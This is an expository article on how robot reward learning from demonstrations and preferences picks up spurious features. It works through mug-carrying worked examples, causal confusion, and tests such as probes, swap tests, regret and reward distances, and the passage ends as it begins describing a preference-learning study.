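# Spurious features in robot reward learning: how irrelevant structure enters learned representations and how to separate it out

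## How a robot infers a reward from people

In reward learning, a robot estimates what a person wants from that person's behaviour or judgements, then plans its movements to fit the estimate. Engineers use it for tasks that people can do, or can at least recognise when they see them done, but cannot easily write down as a rule, such as driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) listed some of what a driver trades off (following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians) and admitted that they could drive competently but could not state the weights with any confidence. A characteristic fault of the approach is that a robot with only a few examples may treat a spurious feature as part of the goal. A spurious feature is an irrelevant aspect of behaviour that went along with the good examples.

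Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person sitting nearby. The person wants the mug to travel in a certain way and gives the robot a few examples. From these, the robot must work out how much the mug's height, its tilt, its distance from the laptop and its distance from the person each matter, if at all. Versions of this scene recur in the research. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, taught an arm to keep a cup away from a laptop, and Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had one deliver a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person.

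A *state* is a description of the scene at one instant. Hwang and colleagues used 19 numbers to describe the position and rotation of the gripper, the objects and the person. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states the robot passes through while doing the task once. A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as the tilt of the mug. A *reward function* scores states or trajectories by how well they fit what the person wants, and the *representation* is the set of features the reward function uses.

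The reward and the representation can change separately. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) describes a person who on some days wants a favourite mug carried low, so that it won't break if it slips, and on other days wants it kept far from the table because steam from a hot meal is confusing the robot's perception. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one with a single shot of espresso can go right beside it. The person's reward changes from day to day, but the features it depends on stay the same.

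### The linear reward

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

Here φ(τ) is the list of the trajectory's k feature values, usually the sum of each feature over all the states in the trajectory, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. A positive weight means the person wants more of the feature, a negative weight means they want less, and a weight of zero means the feature is irrelevant. With a reward of this form, inferring the reward means estimating w.

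Suppose the mug has four features, each scaled from 0 to 1: height above the table, tilt, horizontal closeness to the laptop, and closeness to the person. The person dislikes tilt (weight −2), dislikes closeness to the laptop more (weight −3), and doesn't care about the mug's height or its closeness to them (weight 0 for both). Three possible paths, with invented numbers, then score as follows.

| Path | Height | Tilt | Laptop closeness | Person closeness | Reward |
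|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: round the laptop, on the person's side | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| B: straight over the laptop | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −2.9 |
| C: along the far edge, mug tipped | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |

A weighted sum cannot express everything a person might want. If tilt mattered only while the mug was above the laptop, no choice of the four weights would capture it, and someone would have to write a fifth feature for "tilted and above the laptop". A neural network removes that limit because it can combine its inputs in almost any way. It can also take the raw state as input and compute its own features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) moved from weighted sums of hand-selected features to networks, and *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) applied neural-network costs (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed) to manipulation by real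 robots, "without meticulous feature engineering". But the training examples, which determine only the weights of a linear reward, must also determine the features when a network learns from raw state.

### Inference from demonstrations

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show the robot how to do the task, for instance by guiding its arm by hand. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it.

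One might simply look for a reward under which the demonstration is the best possible trajectory. That rule settles very little. A reward of zero for everything makes all trajectories equally good, so it qualifies. People are also imperfect, and a slightly wobbly demonstration may not be the best trajectory under any sensible reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both difficulties by looking for a probability distribution over trajectories. Many distributions have the same average feature values as the demonstrations. Among these they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the match requires. It has the form

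P(τ) = exp R(τ) / Σ exp R(τ′)

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have given instead. Two trajectories with equal rewards have equal probability, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.7. The person is "noisily optimal": good trajectories are likely, and poor ones are rare without being impossible. Some versions multiply R by a constant β for how closely the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the probability piles up on the best one.

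The values of exp R for paths A, B and C are 0.449, 0.055 and 0.223. If these were the only possible paths, dividing each value by their total would give probabilities of about 62%, 8% and 31%. A demonstration is evidence for a reward only to the extent that it scores well compared with the alternatives, so the robot's conclusion depends on which alternatives it includes in the total.

To fit the weights, the robot starts from a guess and adjusts it to make the demonstrations more probable. For a linear reward, it moves the weights in the direction given by the average features of the demonstrations minus the average features the current guess predicts. Suppose the person demonstrates path A once and the robot's current guess is already correct. The predicted average tilt over the three paths is 0.25 and the demonstrated tilt is 0.1, so the update pushes the tilt weight further down. For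 closeness to the person, the predicted average is 0.45 and the demonstrated value is 0.6, so the update pushes that weight up from its correct value of zero, because the one path the robot saw happened to pass on the person's side. These errors would cancel over many demonstrations drawn from the same distribution, but they might not over one or two.

For a real arm, the denominator is an integral over infinitely many trajectories, which nobody can compute exactly, so practical methods estimate it from a sample. Following earlier work, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues drew their samples from regions that score well under the current reward, where most of the probability lies.

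Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and number of hard left turns, and used the fitted model to predict routes it had not seen. Its most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a prediction based on travel time alone and 75% for an earlier method of reward inference. The gain was modest, and the test used the same road network for training and prediction, so it is weak evidence of how well the learned weights would work in another city. The approach still spread widely. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) described a refinement of it, for environments where chance affects what happens next, as the most popular formulation of inverse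 reinforcement learning at the time. Hwang and colleagues trained their mug-carrying arm with the maximum-entropy objective in 2025.

### Inference from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. Few people can steer seven joints smoothly at once, and nobody can show a robot with an unfamiliar body how to do a backflip. But most people can still tell which of two attempts is better. In a preference query, a person sees two trajectories and chooses the one they prefer.

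The usual model of the answer is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The predicted preference between two trajectories depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

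In the mug example, path A scores −0.8 and path B scores −2.9, a difference of 2.1. The probability that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2.1)), or about 0.89, which makes A about eight times as likely to be chosen as B. The maximum-entropy model gives the same ratio, with 62% for A and 8% for B, because the Bradley-Terry model is the maximum-entropy model restricted to two trajectories.

Training adjusts the reward to make the answers people gave more probable. The standard penalty for each answer, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.12; if they pick B, it is 2.22, and the reward changes much more. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when the better option is obvious. This lowers the predicted probability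 of A from 0.89 to 0.85.

Their contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback was enough to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games tested, with a neural network as the reward and no hand-written features. But each answer carries at most one bit of information, according to Hwang and colleagues, who noted that learning a single reward this way often takes thousands of queries. The formula has hardly changed since 2017. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) uses it to train a reward for self-driving cars from annotators' judgements about which of two drives was more ethically appropriate.

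### Where the features come from

Both models take the features as given or have a network learn them. An engineer who writes the features by hand can put a lot of knowledge into a short list, which lets the robot learn the reward from few examples. Abbeel and Ng proved that, for linear rewards, a robot can match an expert with a number of demonstrations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

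The list of features is hard to get right. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a task much like the mug example, in which an arm holds a cup upright and avoids moving it above electronics. The designers gave this task about 95 yes-or-no features: ranges of distance to objects, ranges of gripper orientation, whether an object is electronic, and the direction of approach to the goal. Small choices in how a feature is defined also matter. In the simulated arm of the SIRL experiments, the laptop feature is *horizontal* distance, so it registers a pass over the laptop at any height. Straight-line distance would seem just as reasonable, but it would let the robot carry coffee over the keyboard if it stayed high enough.

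When the list of features lacks something the person cares about, no setting of the weights can capture it. The robot will still interpret the person's input using the features it has. If a person pushes the arm away from the laptop and the robot has no laptop feature, it may learn instead that the person likes the mug held high.

Raw input avoids omissions of this kind. In the SIRL simulation, a trajectory is 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 in all. These numbers include everything the simulated person cares about, but also a great deal else, since the person's reward depends on only four features. Camera images are larger still, and add lighting, colours and background. A network that takes all of this as input can explain a handful of examples in very many ways, most of which involve something the person never thought about.

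An embedding lies between the two. It is a fairly short, fixed-length list of numbers that a network learns to compute from the raw input. An embedding can leave out most irrelevant information without anyone naming the relevant features in advance. But it may also leave out the wrong things, and its individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 100 papers on this choice of representation in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They said a representation should capture every relevant aspect of the task and no irrelevant ones, with little human effort, and concluded that better structure always takes more of that effort. Engineers can put the effort into providing more varied examples, writing and extending the list of features, or designing side tasks that lead a network towards a good embedding.

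### Why infer a reward at all

Instead of inferring a reward, a robot could copy the person directly. Imitation learning fits a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action, to the demonstrations. It needs no theory of how people choose, which is an advantage because the maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry formulas are both rough approximations of human behaviour. But it also copies the person's mistakes, and the demonstrations provide little guidance once the scene changes. Abbeel and Ng pointed out that replaying an expert's path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different every time. A reward can be applied to new traffic, and they called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

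Transfer to a new environment is also where a wrong feature does harm. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers how well the robot performs in the environment of the demonstrations, and they said that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. As long as the robot's behaviour matches the expert's on the features that count, wrong weights do no harm there. Suppose the robot with the mug has learned weights of −2 for tilt, 0 for laptop closeness and +7 for person closeness. On the original table, this reward also ranks path A first and gives the same 0.89 probability that the person prefers A to B. Now someone moves the laptop directly in front of the person. One path passes over the laptop (tilt 0.1, laptop closeness 0.9, person closeness 0.8), and another stays clear of both the laptop and the person (0.1, 0.1 and 0.2). The person's own reward scores these paths −2.9 and −0.5, so the person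 prefers the second. The learned reward scores them 5.4 and 1.2, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop.

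## What makes a feature spurious, and how to test for it

The robot that carried coffee over the laptop had put a weight of +7 on closeness to the person, a feature the person doesn't care about. A counterfactual test makes "doesn't care" precise. A feature is relevant if changing it, with the rest of the behaviour held fixed, would change how the person values the behaviour in at least one case. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

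If path A's closeness to the person rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on the original table, the person's reward stays at −0.8 but the learned reward rises from 4.0 to 6.1. If its closeness to the laptop rises from 0.2 to 0.5 instead, the person's reward drops to −1.7 and the learned reward stays at 4.0. If the learned weight for height is zero, the four features compare as follows.

| Feature | Person's weight | Learned weight | Status |
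|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | −2 | −2 | relevant and used |
| Height | 0 | 0 | irrelevant and ignored |
| Closeness to the person | 0 | +7 | irrelevant but used: spurious |
| Closeness to the laptop | −3 | 0 | relevant but missing |

Closeness to the person got its weight from a coincidence in the demonstration. Deleting that feature would remove the robot's reason to seek out the person's side, but the robot would still have no reason to avoid the laptop. That problem comes from a missing feature, which needs a different repair.

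It is sometimes physically impossible to change one feature while holding everything else fixed. For example, lowering a mug over a laptop also shortens the straight-line distance between them. A tester can edit one number in the robot's input and leave the rest alone, even when no real scene would produce that input, but a person can only judge scenes they can picture.

### Two requirements for a representation

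Bobu and colleagues want a representation to capture everything relevant, so that some reward built on it can express what the person wants, and nothing irrelevant. They put both requirements into one score for how well the robot's features φ_R match the person's features φ_H:

score = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

The matrix F approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's features. The squared error is zero when these sums equal the person's features for every possible sequence of states. The λ term penalizes each dimension of the robot's representation, so a feature that doesn't reduce the error only lowers the score.

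In the mug example, the person's features are tilt and closeness to the laptop. A robot with only these features has no error and a penalty of 2λ. Adding closeness to the person increases the penalty by λ. A robot with tilt and closeness to the person also has a penalty of 2λ, but it cannot reconstruct closeness to the laptop, because the sum includes scenes where the laptop has moved. If the sum included only the training scenes, where one kind of closeness might predict the other, the same robot could appear to have no error.

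The length penalty is only a rough way to penalize irrelevance, because a network can blend laptop closeness and person closeness into one number, which adds no more length than a number that tracks only one of them. The second requirement is also stricter than the definition of a spurious feature, since it rules out irrelevant features even when the reward gives them no weight. Bobu and colleagues want to exclude these features because they can lead to spurious correlations when someone later learns a reward from the representation.

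### Where the definition strains

An empty mug can pass over a laptop without risk. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) treat this as a change in how much a feature matters, while the person's underlying preference for safety stays the same. Similarly, two steps and ten steps from a stove are equally safe when it is off, but distance matters more as it heats up. Their method adjusts each feature according to the whole state, so the adjusted stove distance should be the same everywhere while the stove is cold. They also had twelve people teach such adjustments and found that preferences about context varied from person to person.

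Whether a feature is relevant depends on the person and the context. A tester who tries only empty mugs will wrongly conclude that the mug's distance from a laptop is irrelevant. The mug's fullness is also relevant, even if no one prefers full mugs to empty ones, because filling the mug makes a path over the laptop worse.

Some features matter only because they affect something else. A person who doesn't want a favourite mug broken cares about its height only if the chance of breakage changes with height, so height stops mattering when that chance is held fixed. In causal modelling, intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, independently of its usual causes, and letting its effects follow. By this convention the mug's height is relevant, at least over a hard floor. A robot that could predict breakage would do better to use that as its feature, because height may stop mattering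 over a thick carpet.

A proxy can also be perfectly reliable. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can confuse running to the right with getting the coin. The direction is still irrelevant by the counterfactual test, since a good player would follow the coin if someone moved it. But if every level the agent will ever play has its coin on the right, the mistake does no harm, so a feature can be spurious without being harmful. It is hard to be sure in advance that a proxy is harmless, though, because a planner searches for whatever scores highest and may find behaviour that itself breaks the link between the proxy and the goal.

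### Causal confusion in policies that copy actions

A related fault affects robots that copy a person's actions without inferring a reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how a network may learn to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives better with the dashboard masked out, even though it then has less information. The paper calls the light a nuisance variable, meaning that it is correlated with the driver's action but doesn't cause it. An intervention that switched the light on would expose this, because the driver wouldn't brake in response.

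They deliberately produced the fault in two standard control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the main comparisons, networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match networks without it or never matched them.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied the brake light example to reward learning. In their hypothetical, a robot learns to assign positive reward to braking while the light is on. A policy learned by imitation that relies on the light fails to brake until the light comes on. A planner with the faulty reward can gain reward by making the light come on, so it might brake on an empty road.

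A bookshelf experiment shows how strongly visual cues can steer the actions a robot learns by imitation. *CUPID* (2025) first reported it, and Agia (2026) describes it again in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*. A real arm had to pull a target book off a shelf, either horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations contained both pulls equally often, but each pull appeared more often with one background colour, and the horizontal pull appeared more often with white. In tests against a white background, the arm succeeded in only 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally with a book still on top, and that book fell.

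To repair the data, Agia estimated how the robot's expected success would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight. The estimate links the actions in trial runs to the demonstrations that made those actions more likely, then weights the links by how each run ended. By this estimate, demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background were harmful. Filtering the demonstrations using the estimate rebalanced the data, and success rose to 84% (21 out of 25). A competing method trained a classifier to tell states in failed runs from states in successful ones, and it appears to have treated the stacked book as the cause of failure. The book was correlated with failure, but the background was causing the robot to choose the wrong pull. The tests used only a white background, so they don't show how the repaired policy would behave against the other colour.

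The other line of work concerns vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several of these models to place a cup on the left or the right. Every training example for the left had a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and every example for the right had a green cup and no towel. They then tested the models on these pairings and on swapped ones. One model, SmolVLA-V1, succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairings. In every swapped trial, it placed the cup on the side that matched the cup and background in training, so it never carried out the instruction.

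The researchers then added a training step they call task scrubbing. An extra classifier learns to identify the task from the visual features, while the visual part of the network learns to make that identification hard. SmolVLA-V1 then followed the instruction in all 40 crossed trials, though the comparison used one training run per condition. The method was less reliable in simulation, where the cue was camera viewpoint. One of three runs with a model called π0.5 still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success with the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%.

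The simulations also suggest that reliance on a spurious cue depends on the model as well as the data. With the same demonstrations and cue, π0 followed the viewpoint in 99% of crossed trials and SmolVLA in none. SmolVLA still succeeded in only 10% of those trials, so it was failing for some other reason.

### Accuracy on held-out data

The easiest check is accuracy on held-out examples. Hwang and colleagues use the *win rate*, which is how often the learned reward and the true reward prefer the same trajectory in a pair drawn from the test set. The win rate depends as much on the test pairs as on the reward. On the original table, the faulty mug reward correctly ranks A over B and A over C but wrongly ranks B over C, for a win rate of two in three. Without path C in the test set, it would get a perfect score. After the laptop moves, it gets the only pair wrong, for a win rate of zero.

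A spurious feature improves predictions on both training and test examples when they come from the same source. Higher test accuracy can even accompany worse behaviour. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that compared a network given the car's past positions with one that was not. The network with past positions predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 0.83 against 0.99. But in simulation it drove little more than half as far as the other network and had almost twice as many collisions.

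Learned rewards have the same weakness. Some models in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) had over 99% accuracy on held-out preferences but still produced poor policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give a general reason in *STARC*, which is that optimising a reward moves the robot away from the data used to measure the reward's accuracy. Testing in new scenes helps, and Hwang and colleagues tested on new arrangements of objects, but a new arrangement doesn't necessarily separate the features that occurred together in training.

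### Probes and swap tests

A linear probe is a model trained to predict a feature from a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers. If it predicts well, the embedding contains information about the feature, but the reward may not use it.

A correlation swap test directly examines whether the robot uses an irrelevant feature. It removes or reverses the correlation that a relevant and an irrelevant feature had in training, then checks which feature the robot follows. If every large cup in training was red, the test would include small red cups and large blue ones.

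The two tests can give conflicting results even in a small example. Suppose an embedding consists of tilt, closeness to the laptop and closeness to the person, and two rewards weight these features differently. The swap test uses the two paths from the moved-laptop scene, where passing near the person now means passing over the laptop.

| Weights (tilt, laptop, person) | Probe for closeness to the person | Score of path over the laptop | Score of path clear of both | Swap test |
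|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, 0 | predicts it exactly | −2.9 | −0.5 | passes |
| −2, 0, +7 | predicts it exactly | 5.4 | 1.2 | fails |

The probe gives the same result in both rows because it doesn't use the reward. For the correct reward, that result is a false alarm. The probe can also miss a cue that the reward depends on. Suppose an embedding contains two numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, and a cue is present exactly when their product is +1. No weighted sum of the two numbers predicts the cue, but a neural-network reward can multiply them and depend completely on the cue.

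Gerigk and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in trained robots. After task scrubbing, their models largely stopped following the visual cue, yet linear probes could still decode the task from the visual features. A separate probe had fallen to chance or below during training. The features kept changing as the model trained, so a probe trained alongside them could not adapt fast enough, while a probe trained afterward had fixed features to learn from. A probe's result therefore depends on when it is trained as well as on what the network contains.

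They also measured how much the instruction, rather than the image, steers the model's internal representation of its action. Penalising attention to the image pushed the instruction's share above 90% in every model they tried. Even so, π0 followed the visual cue in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%. They concluded that the amount of attention does not fully measure what controls the action.

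A swap test should measure both how often the robot does the right thing and how often it does what the cue would predict. SmolVLA succeeded only 10% of the time, but it never did what the viewpoint would predict, so its low success rate isn't evidence that it relied on the viewpoint. In a similar test in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the basic model never completed the instructed task from a swapped camera position and often performed the other task instead, scoring 0.73 for following the cue. Their method trains the model to predict a summary of the near future that stays the same when the viewpoint or background changes. It raised success to 0.58 and lowered the cue score to 0.05.

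Swap tests cover only the cues that somebody thought to swap, and they cannot separate the effects of cues that change together. When Gerigk and colleagues swapped the cup's colour and the towel at once, the result could not show how much each contributed. When they tested colour alone, SmolVLA-V1 followed the cue in only 17.5% of crossed trials, so the towel evidently made a large difference.

### Perturbation, regret and distance

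An alternative to reversing a correlation is to add noise to the irrelevant variables and measure how much the reward varies. Hwang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each irrelevant state variable, repeat this five times, and average the variance of the resulting rewards. In the mug example, where features run from 0 to 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to closeness to the person would give the faulty reward a variance of 7² × 0.1² = 0.49 and the correct reward a variance of zero.

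This test requires knowing in advance which variables are irrelevant. Its result also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward quadruples the variance without changing any choices, and a useless reward that gives every state the same score has zero variance, the best possible result. The noise can also create impossible inputs. Nine of the 19 state variables form the gripper's rotation matrix, and adding independent noise to its entries generally produces a matrix that is no longer a rotation. Hwang and colleagues' own method directly penalises changes in reward under similar noise during training, so a low variance confirms that the training worked but is weaker evidence that the robot will behave well.

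Regret is the person's true reward for the best available trajectory minus their true reward for the trajectory that the learned reward selects. In the moved-laptop scene, the regret is −0.5 − (−2.9) = 2.4. On the original table it is zero, because the faulty reward still selects path A. A badly wrong reward can therefore have zero regret in a single scene.

Hwang and colleagues computed regret by choosing from a fixed set of test trajectories. This takes little computation, but a planner that isn't limited to that set might find a path that exploits the error further. Training a full policy on the learned reward removes this limit, but Skalse and colleagues note that it takes a great deal of computation and that, when the policy does badly, the fault could lie in either the reward or the optimisation.

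Measuring the distance between two reward functions lets us compare them without training a policy. The sum of squared differences between their values is a poor measure of that distance. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing any of the robot's choices. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that are almost the same distance from any other reward, even though they rank all behaviour in opposite orders.

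*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes harmless differences between two rewards before comparing them. One such difference is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any score for states and γ is the discount on future reward. A bonus for progress towards the delivery point can take this form, and it leaves the best policy unchanged even if the person doesn't value progress itself. EPIC cancels shaping, computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and gives the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 when the adjusted rewards agree perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. In the paper's tests, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments.

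Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's guarantees are too weak because they cover only optimal policies. DARD, a later variant, accounts for how the environment responds to actions but has no regret bound. STARC, their own family of distances, standardises each reward, divides it by its size and compares the results. It gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees low regret and a large one means high regret is possible. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions and exclude states the robot cannot reach, so if the laptop never moves in the test environment, a small distance does not guarantee low regret in the scene where it has moved.

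Regret and all of these distances also require the true reward. Researchers have it in a simulation, where they wrote it themselves, but not when a robot learns from a real person. A swap test only requires a person to look at two crossed cases and say which is better.

### Saliency maps and made-up inputs

A saliency map shows which parts of an input most affect a network's output. Michaud and colleagues made such maps for learned rewards by calculating how much the reward changes with each pixel, and by blurring one region at a time. They trained the reward models to match the true rewards directly, which should be easier than learning from people's noisy judgements.

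In one grid game, an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The true rule takes the goal's position from the image before the move and checks whether the agent covers it afterwards. The saliency map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the move. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the learned reward was 0 whenever a goal was visible and 1 otherwise, since the agent hides the goal when it arrives. When they tested this with images they had made, the learned reward was close to 1 if the goal was erased, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 if there were two goals, although the agent had just reached one of them.

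Testing with made-up images applies the counterfactual definition to the network itself, and it resolved a question that the map had left open. A person still had to study the map, form a guess and draw images to test it, which is slow and may not work for rewards whose faults are less clear-cut.

Neither method shows whether the fault will harm behaviour. In the Atari game Seaquest, the most salient region was the score display, and removing it made the learned reward much noisier. But a policy trained on the noisy reward earned 540 points, 58% of the 934 earned by one trained on the true reward. With the display present, the equivalent figure was only 41% (712 against 1,746). In the grid game, policies trained on the wrong rule did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even with a second goal on the board. To find a case where the error would matter, Michaud and colleagues had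 to imagine a board with an object that erased every goal when touched. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object.

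## Why demonstrations and preferences leave irrelevant features in

The mug robot learned to value closeness to the person from a single demonstration. The usual training rules can produce spurious features like this even without bad luck, when the person answers every question honestly and the optimiser works perfectly. Two features may always change together in the data, the update rule assigns reward to whatever is unusual about the demonstrations, and a network usually has far more inputs than the person gives answers. A planner that maximises the learned reward then tends to reach states where these correlations no longer hold.

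### Features that change together

Suppose a lamp stands right beside the laptop in every training scene. The person wants the mug kept away from the laptop and doesn't care about the lamp. Let φ₁ be the mug's distance from the laptop and φ₂ its distance from the lamp, with true weights of 2 and 0. Whenever one path passes farther from the laptop than another, it also passes farther from the lamp, by the same amount Δ. The Bradley-Terry probability that the person prefers the first path is then

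P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁Δ + w₂Δ))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂)Δ))

Only the sum of the two weights affects the predicted answers, so the pairs (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and even (−5, 7) predict every answer equally well. No number of further answers of this kind will distinguish them.

Something other than the data has to determine the choice. Engineers often add a small penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for (2, 0) and only 2 for (1, 1), so training ends near (1, 1). Without the penalty, gradient descent that starts from equal weights also ends near (1, 1), because both weights receive the same update at every step. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which engineers use to keep the number of features small, doesn't favor any of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), since the sum is 2 for all three.

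Now someone moves the lamp. Path A, with features (1, 0), stays far from the laptop but passes right by the lamp. Path B, with features (0.4, 0.9), passes closer to the laptop and far from the lamp. The person's reward is 2 for A and 0.8 for B. The learned reward is 1 for A and 1.3 for B, so the robot takes B, the path nearer the laptop.

The split can be worse than even. If the lamp feature changed by 2Δ whenever the laptop feature changed by Δ, perhaps because an engineer chose different units, the smallest weights that fit would be (0.4, 0.8). The lamp would then account for 80% of every predicted difference in reward. The penalty gives more weight to the feature with the larger numerical variation, whether or not that feature is relevant.

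*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives a general guarantee with the same gap. For a linear reward learned from n comparisons, it bounds the error e (the learned weights minus the true ones), measured as √(eᵀΣe), by a quantity that shrinks as 1/√n. Σ is built from the feature differences in the training comparisons, so the square of this measure is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward difference over those comparisons. In the lamp example, e is (−1, 1) and every feature difference has the form (Δ, Δ), so the mistake is always zero and the guarantee holds even though the weights are wrong.

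### Unusual features gain weight

The maximum-entropy update (demonstrated averages minus predicted ones) creates a further problem with demonstrations. Suppose the person again demonstrates path A, but the robot starts with every weight at zero and so assigns equal probability to paths A, B and C.

| Feature | Demonstrated | Predicted | First push on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
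| Tilt | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Closeness to the laptop | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Closeness to the person | 0.60 | 0.37 | +0.23 |

The person cares about neither height nor closeness to themselves. Height gets no push because path A's height happens to be average, but closeness gets the largest push of the four because the demonstrated path is unusual in that respect. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the assumption behind the rule: the features an expert often "visits" implicitly reveal the expert's preferences.

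A better optimiser wouldn't remove the irrelevant features. For linear rewards the log-likelihood is concave, as *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the same difference in feature averages can also be the error signal for training a neural network.

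The rule gives some protection against side effects. If every path clear of the laptop had to pass near the person, a robot with the right laptop weight would already predict closeness to the person, and the push would vanish. Chance differences also shrink with more demonstrations, and the typical error in average closeness to the person falls from 0.19 after one demonstration to 0.02 after a hundred. But more demonstrations don't average out a habit. If the person always reaches round the same side of the table because they are right-handed, a hundred demonstrations will all contain the same detour, and the model can only represent it as something the person wants.

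### More inputs than answers

With two or four features, a person could probably spot a coincidence by looking, but the SIRL simulation has 2,037 numbers per trajectory. Even if the reward were a plain weighted sum of these, 100 preference answers could constrain the weights in at most 100 directions. The weights could change in at least 1,937 other directions without affecting any prediction about the training pairs. A neural network leaves even more undetermined because it can also combine its inputs in many ways.

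Robot states also contain redundant information, since the joint angles already determine where the gripper is. This redundancy reduces the weight on the relevant feature. If nine irrelevant inputs rise and fall with one relevant input, the squared penalty splits a total weight of 2 equally among all ten, so the relevant input gets only 0.2.

*CIVIL* (2025) makes a similar argument about robots that copy actions. The number of demonstrations they need grows exponentially with the dimension of the input, which is a good reason to compress camera images into a few features. But if the images contain misleading correlations, the compressed features won't explain the person's actions, no matter how many demonstrations the person gives.

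### Planning away from the data

The wrong weights did no harm until someone moved the lamp. Other coincidences come only from the choices of the people who supplied the data, and the robot can break these without any change in the scene. Under the faulty mug reward, which puts a weight of +7 on closeness to the person, path A scores 4.0. A path with the same tilt that presses the mug against the person has a closeness of 1 and scores 6.8. No demonstration contained a path like this, so the data gave no evidence against it, and a planner that can reach such a path will choose it.

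### The arm that folded and spun

Tien, He and colleagues describe their paper *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this failure in rewards learned from preferences. They used three main simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

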